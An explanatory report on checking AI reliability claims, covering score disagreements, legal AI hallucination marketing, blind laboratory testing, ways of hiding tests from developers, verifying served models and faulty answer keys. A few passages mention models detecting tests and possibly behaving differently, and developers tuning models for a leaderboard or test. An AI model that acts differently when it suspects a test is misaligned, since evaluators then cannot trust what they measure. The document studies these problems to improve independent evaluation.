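The 7.2% is a share of the roughly 900 pairings with more than one reporting party, so about 65 of them contained a disagreement. The 51.9% is a share of 181 "metric groups", in each of which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same metric of the same benchmark. In 94 of these groups, the scores differed by more than the threshold. The 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairings, so some 700 of the 900 pairings apparently had no comparable scores, and the lower rate includes them all as pairings without disagreement. The higher rate is the better guide to how often scores disagree when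 they can be compared.

This does not mean that half of developers' figures are wrong, because the threshold takes no account of sampling error. On a mathematics test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers are worth 6.7 points, so chance alone can trigger the flag. On a test with 10,000 questions, a four-point difference would almost certainly be real, but the threshold would miss it. It would also miss the difference between 99% and 96%, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in reliability, because the second model makes four times as many errors.

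Some of the disagreements are between outside organisations. Two of them gave Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so they may have tested different ones. In a manual check, the software that Reuel and colleagues used to match differently written names was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some apparent disagreements may come from comparing scores on different tests.

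Missing settings make it hard to tell which explanation is right. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic ones, the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the records. In the 180 pairings with both a developer's result and an outside one, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published their settings in documents that aren't in the database, since DeepSeek and Z.ai both recommend settings for their models.

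### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Companies that build products on AI models also make reliability claims, which can be less precise than a benchmark score. In 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold AI tools that answered lawyers' questions using documents retrieved from a legal database. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that legal research services promised to "avoid" hallucinations or guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. The services gave no hard evidence for these claims and did not precisely define a hallucination.

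Stanford researchers then tested the tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their study, found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This was better than GPT-4 on its own, but still far too often to justify the advertising.

LexisNexis objected through its chief product officer, who told the legal news service Law360 that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). LexisNexis (2024) also restated its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". This promise is narrower than it may sound, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it follows. The researchers counted anything factually untrue as a hallucination, so both sides could have been right about what they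 measured. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would probably have expected something closer to the researchers' definition.

Others questioned the study's method and fairness, and within about a week of releasing the first version, Stanford agreed to extend it (LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024)). The results are also dated now, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products.

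The obvious remedy is to test the current versions, which the benchmarking company Vals AI has tried to do. Its first report, in February 2025, compared legal AI tools with human lawyers on seven kinds of task. Vendors chose which tasks to enter. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, Thomson Reuters entered its CoCounsel tool for four tasks, and it beat the lawyers at all four and had the highest average across them. The legal publisher vLex entered its tool for more than four tasks, but it beat the lawyers at only three. The scores don't show whether CoCounsel is the better product or Thomson Reuters had a good idea of which tasks to avoid.

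LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research, which Vals AI had postponed to a later report. LexisNexis said a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date (Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025)). Some other vendors complained that they had never heard of the study, and Vals AI responded by publicly inviting vendors to join the next one (LawSites' *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors* (2025)).

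Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes a legal research report, published in October 2025, that tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. The AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers, but Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the three largest legal research platforms were missing. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark did not suit tools built for large organisations. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took the test and then did not want its results published.

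Withdrawals like these would distort the results even if all the products were equally good. Suppose every product is right 80% of the time. On 200 questions, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If every vendor that scores below 80% withdraws, the remaining scores will average about 82%. In practice the products surely differ, which makes the distortion worse. The Vals AI report also doesn't show whether LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have fixed the problems that the Stanford researchers found, because it includes neither company's tool.

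### Claims without an outside check

Developers' GPQA Diamond scores are easy to check because the questions are public, a computer can mark the answers, and anyone with access to the model can run them. A developer that inflated its score would run an obvious risk of being caught. The good agreement between developers' and outside scores on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence about claims that outsiders cannot easily test.

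Developers report most frontier scores themselves, and independent confirmation follows weeks to months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). The assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the model did, which is quick by that standard, but customers who chose the model in its first three weeks had only Z.ai's own figures to rely on.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models and finds that only eight include any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different. In only eight did they rerun the rival models under the same conditions as their own. Different test settings could easily produce a lead of a point or two over a copied score.

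Developers sometimes publish no figures for important properties, and customers can't tell from the omission whether the results would be good or bad. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions, or its safeguards against misuse. When CAISI tested these, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked, but the model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

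Conclusions about safety are even harder to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, argues that claims become less reproducible as their consequences grow. Anyone can try to repeat a benchmark score, but a developer's judgement that a model is safe enough to release often has no traceable method behind it. This fits the finding that outsiders report most safety benchmark results, since they can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests but cannot repeat the reasoning a company used to reach a decision from those results.

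Nearly all of these comparisons also measure average accuracy, so they are little help in judging whether a model gets the same question right every time. Humanity's First Exam measures that. Google wrote and ran the exam, so it is mildly reassuring that, as Rojas notes, no Google model came top. But the results for Gemini are still a developer's own figures, and the results for every other company's models come from a competitor.

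## How can a test be kept blind?

An outside test predicts a model's everyday performance only if the developer treats the test like any other work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from laboratories. In several studies, researchers sent laboratories the same kind of sample in both declared tests, where the laboratory knows which samples are tests but not their values, and blind tests, where the samples are disguised as routine work.

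### Laboratories do worse on disguised samples

The clearest comparison of open and blind testing concerns lead in blood. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues disguised material from two American state programmes as patients' specimens and sent it to up to 42 certified laboratories, which also received the same material openly. A result was acceptable if it fell within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. The laboratories got 4.5% of the open samples wrong and 17.7% of the blind ones. If a laboratory had exactly these error rates and its errors were independent, it would get at least four out of five samples right in 98% of open rounds but only 78% of blind ones.

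In the study's first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories showed a statistically significant difference between their results on declared and disguised samples. Seven of the 22 passed on the declared samples but fell below the 80% pass mark on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories take special care over declared samples, but that the differences are mostly too small to matter clinically. That may be true of most laboratories, but a testing scheme is meant to find the exceptions, and declared samples alone would have missed failures at nearly a third of these laboratories.

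The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar gap in tests for lead in house dust and paint. For EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), twelve customers of accredited laboratories slipped test samples into their ordinary batches. All the laboratories had recently passed a declared round with samples from the same production batches, yet about 11% of the results on the disguised samples fell outside the limits used in that round. The perfect pass rate in the declared round is a rough estimate, because each laboratory had analysed only one declared sample of each type. The blind failures came from a minority of the laboratories.

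Extra care may not explain the whole gap. Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, points out that declared samples usually enter a laboratory's process late. A disguised sample also goes through reception, booking-in and routine reporting, where errors can occur that would not affect a declared sample. Some of the extreme values in the EPA study were reporting mistakes, which give the customer a wrong number even when the measurement was sound.

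Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control, in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), had treatment clinics submit prepared urine samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories as if they came from patients. For samples that contained amphetamines, the laboratories' error rates ranged from 19% to 100%. An industry official told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that declared drug tests at the time usually showed accuracy of 90% to 95%. Those tests involved different laboratories and samples, so the difference does not measure the effect of blinding.

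Laboratories sometimes score higher on declared tests, but not always. New York State sent laboratories blood-gas samples by post and also presented some at unannounced inspections. Rej reports average scores of 91.6% by post and 87.6% at inspections, a small but statistically significant difference. For cholesterol, laboratories did no better on declared tests. Inspectors collected leftover blood from patients whose cholesterol the laboratories had already measured, and the state measured it again by a reference method. About 88% of the laboratories' results were within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% in declared proficiency tests.

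The difference between these tests may come from how much staff can do to prepare. They can recalibrate a blood-gas analyser or change its electrodes before a scheduled test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate instruments for test samples. It also describes averaging repeated measurements, which the American handling rules forbid. Rej cites a survey suggesting that special treatment was common in the 1980s, although in his experience it sometimes makes results worse because it disrupts staff routine.

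Disguising a test as real casework takes work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has run a blind programme since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invent suspects, take genuine case numbers from the police records system and pack the evidence in police envelopes. They buy blood with a known alcohol content for fake drink-driving cases. For fingerprint cases, they entered five volunteers' prints in the local database under false names. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 samples, and analysts had spotted only 51 (about 5%), though analysts may have had suspicions they did not report.

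### Theranos

The best-known accusation of special treatment concerns Theranos, an American company that claimed to run accurate blood tests on a drop from a fingertip. Fortune (2015) reported that former employees had told the Wall Street Journal the company may have cheated on proficiency testing. They said it had run the samples on conventional machines instead of its own device, the Edison. If so, the scores reflected the accuracy of the conventional machines, even though some patients' results came from the Edison.

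Federal inspectors visited the laboratory that autumn. Theranos later said the inspectors had issued no findings on the alleged cheating, in a statement reproduced in KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*. But CMS, the agency that oversees American clinical laboratories, found other serious faults. Its letter *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) lists five major failures, covering blood-cell testing, analytic systems, and the laboratory's director, technical supervisor and testing staff.

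CMS also criticised how Theranos followed up its proficiency results. In one 2014 round, four of its five results for troponin, a marker of heart damage, fell outside the acceptable range for all participants. Theranos had no peer group for its analyser, and CMS concluded that the company had judged its results against an inappropriate range of its own.

In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its former president, Ramesh Balwani, who had been charged with defrauding investors and patients. Nguyen (2025), writing for the court in *USA v. Holmes*, recounts that only twelve kinds of test ever ran on Theranos's Edison device. She also describes demonstrations in which guests believed a Theranos device was analysing their blood. The device was running an empty program, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies'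 machines.

The claim about proficiency samples remains an allegation, but the demonstrations involved the same kind of swap. An AI developer could do this far more easily, by routing one account's requests to a different model.

A testing scheme for AI can try to hide four things from the developer: the questions before the test, the questions after it, the fact that a test is taking place, and who the tester is. Hiding one does not guarantee that the others stay hidden. For example, a developer that has never seen the questions may still know who is asking them.

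### Keeping questions secret before the test

If a test question has leaked into a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory. Suppose a model can correctly answer 88% of a certain kind of question it hasn't seen, but a third of the test items have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.88, or 92%. A leak of that size would hide the shortfall in the earlier example, where a developer claims 92% for a model whose true rate is 88%.

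Providers usually keep the test items private and publish only a few examples. This prevents accidental training on the questions, but it depends on everyone who handles them. A question writer may reuse material from an old exam or also work for a developer. Developers may also have access to items that the public cannot see. Most of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath are unpublished, but OpenAI commissioned them and received most of them with their solutions.

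Writing new items for each round shortens the time they have to be kept secret. It can also reveal earlier leaks. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match an old public set called GSM8K. Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading ones showed little or no drop. Those models are now old, but a provider can use the same method in every round.

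To check for leaks, a provider could mix 500 reused items with 500 fresh ones. If a model gets 92% of the reused items right and 88% of the fresh ones, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which gives a z of about 2.1. That would be reason to suspect a leak if the two sets are equally hard, but harder fresh items could produce the same gap for an honest developer.

### Keeping questions secret afterwards

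*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines closed models as those that outsiders can reach only through controlled interfaces. When a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send every question to the developer. The tester keeps the answer key, but the developer has skilled staff and capable models that can work out the answers. This mainly compromises later rounds if the tester reuses the questions, which is possible because a question, unlike a laboratory's blood sample, is not used up by testing.

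Outside testing also creates risks for developers. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, include theft of the model and accidental exposure of confidential information among them. A testing scheme has to work even though the developer will not hand over its model and the test provider would rather keep its questions private.

The simplest arrangement is a no-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete the questions and the model's answers after processing them and not to train on them. Such agreements often make exceptions for detecting misuse or complying with a court order, and the provider cannot inspect the servers to check compliance. But the provider can plant a few questions that contain an invented fact found nowhere else. If a later model reproduces the fact, somebody has kept the questions. If it does not, the provider has learned little, since the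 developer may have used the other questions or removed the planted ones.

Some developers also sell their models through cloud companies that promise not to pass customers' prompts back to the developer. A provider that uses such a service has to trust the cloud company instead of the developer. That helps if the cloud company has no stake in the result, but some cloud companies invest in developers or build their own models.

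Running the test in a secure enclave would rely less on promises. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the provider sends in its encrypted questions. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the software it is running, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

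*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses enclaves as a way for evaluators to examine a model without exposing its secrets. According to the paper, such tools probably must handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Both sides also have to trust the chip, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

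Until enclaves are practical for the largest models, it is safest to assume that a question sent to a developer's server is no longer secret. The test provider can still use that question to test open-weight models on its own computers, where their developers never see it, but needs new questions for closed models.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software on hidden data for many years. Developers send NIST a compiled program that follows a published specification, and NIST runs it on its own computers, so developers do not receive the test photographs. These include police mugshots and images from visa applications and border crossings. NIST then publishes each program's error rates under the developer's name.

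Before submitting a program, the developer runs it on a small set of sample images and sends NIST the output. NIST repeats the run on its own machines to confirm that the output matches. This rules out the common excuse that a program scored badly because the tester installed it wrongly.

NIST also limits how often a developer can submit. In its main test of whether two photographs show the same person, the limit is about once every four months. Without a limit, a developer could benefit from luck even if it never saw a test image. If it submitted ten equally good versions and advertised the best result, that result would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high.

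This arrangement keeps the photographs secret before and after the test, so NIST can use the same ones for years and measure progress against them. It does not hide that a test is taking place or who is running it. Limits on processing time rule out extremely slow programs, but a developer can still submit a prototype that it never intends to sell.

A scheme could already treat open-weight language models this way. The developer of a closed model would have to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The tester would also need specialised hardware to run the model. The weights may be only part of what customers use, since the product can include search tools, filters and standing instructions, which the developer would also have to supply.

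### Hiding the test and the tester

Even if the questions are private, a developer that recognises the tester's account could give it more computation or a better model. A tester can guard against this by buying access as an ordinary customer, at the standard price and with the default settings, through an account with no visible link to the scheme.

Such access is a poor option for evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that a commercial model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that request limits can leave an evaluator with too few results. Request limits would also slow down a reliability test. But safeguards are part of what customers buy, so a test of a reliability claim should normally leave them on. If a filter blocks a hospital's legitimate medical question, the hospital gets no answer, even if the underlying model could have given one.

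Even if a tester uses an ordinary account, payment details, a network address or a pattern of use, such as a thousand unrelated exam questions in one afternoon, may identify its owner. Using a false name may also break the developer's terms of service. The EPA study suggests a way to avoid both problems, which is to ask real customers to submit the test questions. If 20 hospitals and clinics each added ten test questions a day to their normal traffic, the test provider would have 1,000 answers in five days. But recruiting customers is difficult. Many of those that EPA approached were small organisations with little capacity to take part, and the study reimbursed participants for the cost of the analyses.

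Using customers' accounts hides the tester, but the questions can still reveal the test. Exam questions are usually tidy and self-contained, with one correct answer, while real requests have missing details and irrelevant attachments. A provider therefore has to study ordinary work before imitating it, as the Houston staff did. Models may also detect a test and behave differently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, as the news site Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

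Realistic questions can also be too easy. *Blind testing in firearms* cites complaints that forensic proficiency tests lack difficulty, a problem that disguising the tests would not fix.

A scheme could avoid having to disguise test questions by marking answers the AI has already given to real ones. New York's inspectors similarly checked cholesterol results that laboratories had already reported for real patients. A hospital would keep a month of the AI's answers, remove anything that identified patients, and give the provider a random sample to mark. The developer could not have given those requests special treatment, because nobody had yet picked them for a test. However, real questions come without an answer key, so experts would have to establish the right answer to each one. Removing every identifying detail from medical records is also difficult, and the result would cover only one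 hospital's use of the model.

Developers could agree to blind testing in advance without knowing when it will happen or which accounts will be used. Their agreement would resolve any conflict with the terms of service, and the uncertainty might change their behaviour even when no test is under way. Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional blind tests could discourage laboratories from taking extra care with samples they know are tests.

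Combining declared and blind tests would also show whether a developer favours the test provider over ordinary customers. Suppose the provider splits 2,000 questions at random, sends half from its own account and sends the rest through ordinary customers. If the model gets 92% right for the provider and 88% for the customers, the 4-point gap is about three times its standard error of 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both halves would have to use identical settings, or the provider might mistake a difference in settings for favouritism.

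### Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

A test can mislead even when its judges don't know which models they are comparing. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The entry ranked second, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta had disclosed this, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected of developers, and changed its rules. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

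The voters did not know which model had written which answer, so favouritism towards Meta cannot explain the score. The problem was that they were voting on a model that customers could not get. Meta had also had plenty of chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release.

If a model's weights are public, the tester can compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the tested file and the public file have the same hash, they are the same model. This check does not help a customer who uses the model through a hosting company, because the company may run a cheaper version.

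A tester can check a hosted model by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer reveals little, but the frequencies of different answers help identify the model. Suppose the reference copy completes a certain sentence with "river" 60 times in 100, and the hosted model does so 40 times in 100. The difference of 20 percentage points is about 2.9 times its standard error of about 7 points, so the two are probably not running in the same way.

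Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), developed a version of this check that compares whole answers over many prompts. When they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights.

Such methods catch crude substitutions better than subtle ones. Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that text-only tests struggle to detect a model whose weights have been stored less precisely, or a service that substitutes another model for only some requests. Tests work better when they can use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. But many services withhold these probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use them to infer confidential details such as a model's size.

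A closed model has no public reference copy, so the tester can instead record answers from its own account during the test, then send the same prompts from customers' accounts and compare. A difference shows that the accounts are not getting the same service, but it does not prove deception, because the developer may have updated the model in between or the product may choose among several models according to the request. Sending the prompts from both kinds of account within the same hour would make an update a less likely explanation.

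The comparison also has to continue after the test, because a developer could supply the same model to everyone on the day of the test and replace it with a cheaper one a month later. A testing provider that repeats a few dozen prompts every week from ordinary accounts has a fair chance of noticing a large change, and can then rerun the full test with new questions.

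## How should the test items and their correct answers be chosen?

Nobody can test a claim of 99% reliability with an answer key that is wrong 3% of the time, because even a perfect model would score only about 97%. Several well-known AI benchmarks have had answer keys with much higher error rates.

### Four ways to set an assigned value

Laboratories most trust assigned values that come from a reference method, because other substances in the sample barely affect it. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) describes how the German scheme provider INSTAND assigns values for testosterone this way. Its staff add a weighed amount of testosterone made with heavier carbon atoms to the serum. The added and natural testosterone go through the same extraction, so losses affect both equally, and the ratio between them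 gives the original concentration. The staff measure each sample six times over three days and state an uncertainty for the result.

Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) note in *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* that providers have only consensus values for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, because it has no reference method. In AI, the closest equivalent to a reference method is a mechanical check, such as a program that runs the model's code or a proof checker that verifies each step of a proof. These checks can also go wrong, for instance by testing for something the question didn't require, and few everyday requests have one.

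When a provider prepares a sample by adding a weighed amount of a substance, the assigned value will be wrong if the substance is impure or breaks down in the post, or if the material already contained some of it. The AI counterpart is an item built backwards from its answer, such as a fault planted in working software. The risk is that the question also fits other answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished physics problems, one of which shows a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The problem's author already knew the equation, but no agent found it, and the paper acknowledges that the solution involves some play on the wording.

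Most hard benchmarks rely on experts to write questions, solve them and sometimes check each other's work. Experts make mistakes, and a checker who reads the author's solution first can easily repeat them. Ordinary annotators can agree even less. In *VQA v2*, a set of questions about photographs, ten people answered each question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that for 13% of the questions, at most three of the ten gave the official answer. One official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people had given.

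If the correct answer were set by a consensus of the participants, it would be the answer that most of the tested models give, and a model that was right when the others were wrong would lose a mark.

### How often answer keys are wrong

Expert mathematicians contributed FrontierMath's problems, and other experts vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the three easier tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4, the research-level set. Faulty problems therefore made up 43% of the easier tiers (128 of 300) and 38% of Tier 4 (19 of 50), although Epoch AI gives 40% for Tier 4 in the notes to its index of model capabilities.

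If 43% of the problems were unusable, a perfect model would have scored about 57%. Epoch AI corrects for this in its index by rescaling the old scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%, which turns 40% into about 70%. The correction assumes that no model ever matched a faulty answer key. If a model often did, we should suspect that it had seen the answers before, because that is the most likely way to arrive at a particular wrong answer to a hard problem.

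Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, traces faulty items to ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading faults, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key is "4". Processing errors also make some correct keys wrong. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an item whose original solution gives 6 but whose stored key is 12, because the software took the last boxed number.

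In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a group led from Yale University, published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit of six physics benchmarks. Physicists examined questions in their own subfields and, of 308 faults, attributed 194 to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One question called for the energy of a system of interacting spins but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, although the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

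On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the group's experts dropped 86 of the 202 questions. The score rose because the total shrank, with about 96 right answers out of 202 before the correction and about 91 out of 116 after it. For this benchmark, the experts had reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in an earlier run. They would have missed any question where the model matched a wrong answer key, so the corrected score is probably somewhat too high.

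On another of the six, CritPt, the same model scored 82.6% on 56 questions before the experts repaired any of them. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions and derived their own, so the gap must come from different answer keys, grading or test settings. Nobody can tell which without comparing the two keys.

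TheoPhysEval had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, ended with 49 of 50 problems right, but Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. They asked the experts who had supplied those problems to look again, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra was right in every such case. An automated check after the final runs also found two questions that did not specify a convention, and the key now accepts either choice. As in the Yale audit, people rechecked the key because answers appeared to be wrong, so an expert's error that Astra shared would have gone unnoticed.

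A fairer audit also examines questions that the models got right. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports such an audit of 612 medical questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. Claude worked out its own answer before judging the published answer key, and did not know how other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined each objection. Objections to 125 questions survived this review. Those questions included 13% of the ones on which the four leading models disagreed and more than half of the ones that all twelve models had missed, but at most 10% of a random sample that all twelve had got right.

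Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the ranking. Wrong answer keys may therefore have little effect on how models rank but still invalidate a test of whether a model is right 99% of the time.

A scheme provider should check a random sample of its answer keys, as well as those that differ from models' answers, and publish the error rate it finds. If 3 of 200 randomly chosen keys were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%. That rate would be low enough to test a claim of 90% reliability, but not one of 99%.

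### Can agreement among models replace the key?

Agreement among models is a good way to find some wrong answer keys. In a preprint of December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. All twelve agreed on an answer that contradicted the key in 69 cases, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of those 63. Yue and Vance could not settle the other six.

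One question asked what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous disagreement missed most of the wrong keys that an earlier expert review had found, though. MMLU-Redux had identified and corrected 85 wrong keys among these questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys. If unanimous disagreement catches the same 40% of wrong keys elsewhere, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 158 in total, or 3% of the questions.

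Different models also make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this in three models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the questions, so that the two models' answers no longer lined up, reduced this to 26% to 27%. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the difference, because two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong. But the rest is a real tendency to err together, so a second model's agreement adds less evidence than an independent opinion would.

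Models also differ from each other in their answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that pairs of older models scoring above 60% on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions. If two models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about half.

Whether to trust the models' unanimous answer over the key depends largely on how hard the questions are. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong and that the models unanimously give the right answer to half of those questions, which correctly flags 15 keys. If the questions are easy, the models might unanimously give the same wrong answer to only one question with a correct key, so 15 of the 16 flagged keys would be wrong. If the questions are hard, this might happen 30 times, and only 15 of the 45 flagged keys would be wrong.

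In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) show that a model's unanimous answers are wrong much more often on harder questions. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer each medical question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement among twelve leading models from three companies is much stronger evidence than agreement among eight answers from one small model, so these rates don't predict how often a panel like Yue and Vance's would be wrong. They do apply to a provider that asks one model repeatedly and treats the most common answer as correct.

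Challenging a unanimous answer helps only a little. When Wang and colleagues gave the model documents with arguments against its answer, it abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

Human checks of such alarms also give mixed results. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a manual check of three questions from GPQA Diamond, an expert-level science test. One had independent evidence that its answer key was wrong, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

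Outside exams, there may be no consensus to use as the correct answer. The fact-checking company Lenz asked five frontier models to rate 1,000 claims that its users had submitted, on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims that all five rated. They were unanimous on about half of the clearly true or false claims but on only about a tenth of those in between. Real requests often fall in between, so a provider that kept only the items on which models agree would have an unusually easy test.

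Models are therefore better used to flag possible errors in the answer key than to produce it. A provider can run several models from different developers on its draft items, then send every item where their answers conflict with the key to an expert, who solves it without seeing the key or the models' answers. If the expert's answer matches the models' instead of the key, the provider corrects or drops the item before the round begins.

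### Do the items behave like real requests?

A test with a correct answer key can still mislead if its items are easier or harder than the work they represent. Laboratories call this the problem of commutability. The Dutch provider SKML sent laboratories both its usual processed material and commutable samples for six enzymes. Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, report that results varied between laboratories by 4.6% to 10.8% on the usual material and by 2.2% to 4.9% on the commutable samples, so roughly half of the apparent disagreement came from the usual material.

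INSTAND's hormone study examined the problem separately for each manufacturer. In three surveys in 2020 and 2021, German laboratories could measure fresh, untreated serum alongside the usual processed samples, which contain added hormones and stabilisers. Siemens's Immulite testosterone test read 3.6% below the reference value on the processed samples and 28.4% below on the fresh serum. A laboratory using this test would have looked accurate in an ordinary round while giving patients results more than a quarter too low.

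The processed samples could also make a test look worse than it was, as happened in one survey with Beckman's progesterone test. The study covered 19 combinations of hormone and manufacturer and found the processed samples very likely unsuitable for two, with inconclusive results for four more.

Question writers process AI test items too, when they tidy up problems from real work. Some changes only make an item easier to mark. To avoid relying on an AI judge to compare formulas, Chandra and colleagues gave the agents values for all the quantities, including irrelevant ones, and asked for a number. This makes marking more dependable, but a physicist would often want the formula, and a model could be better at one than the other.

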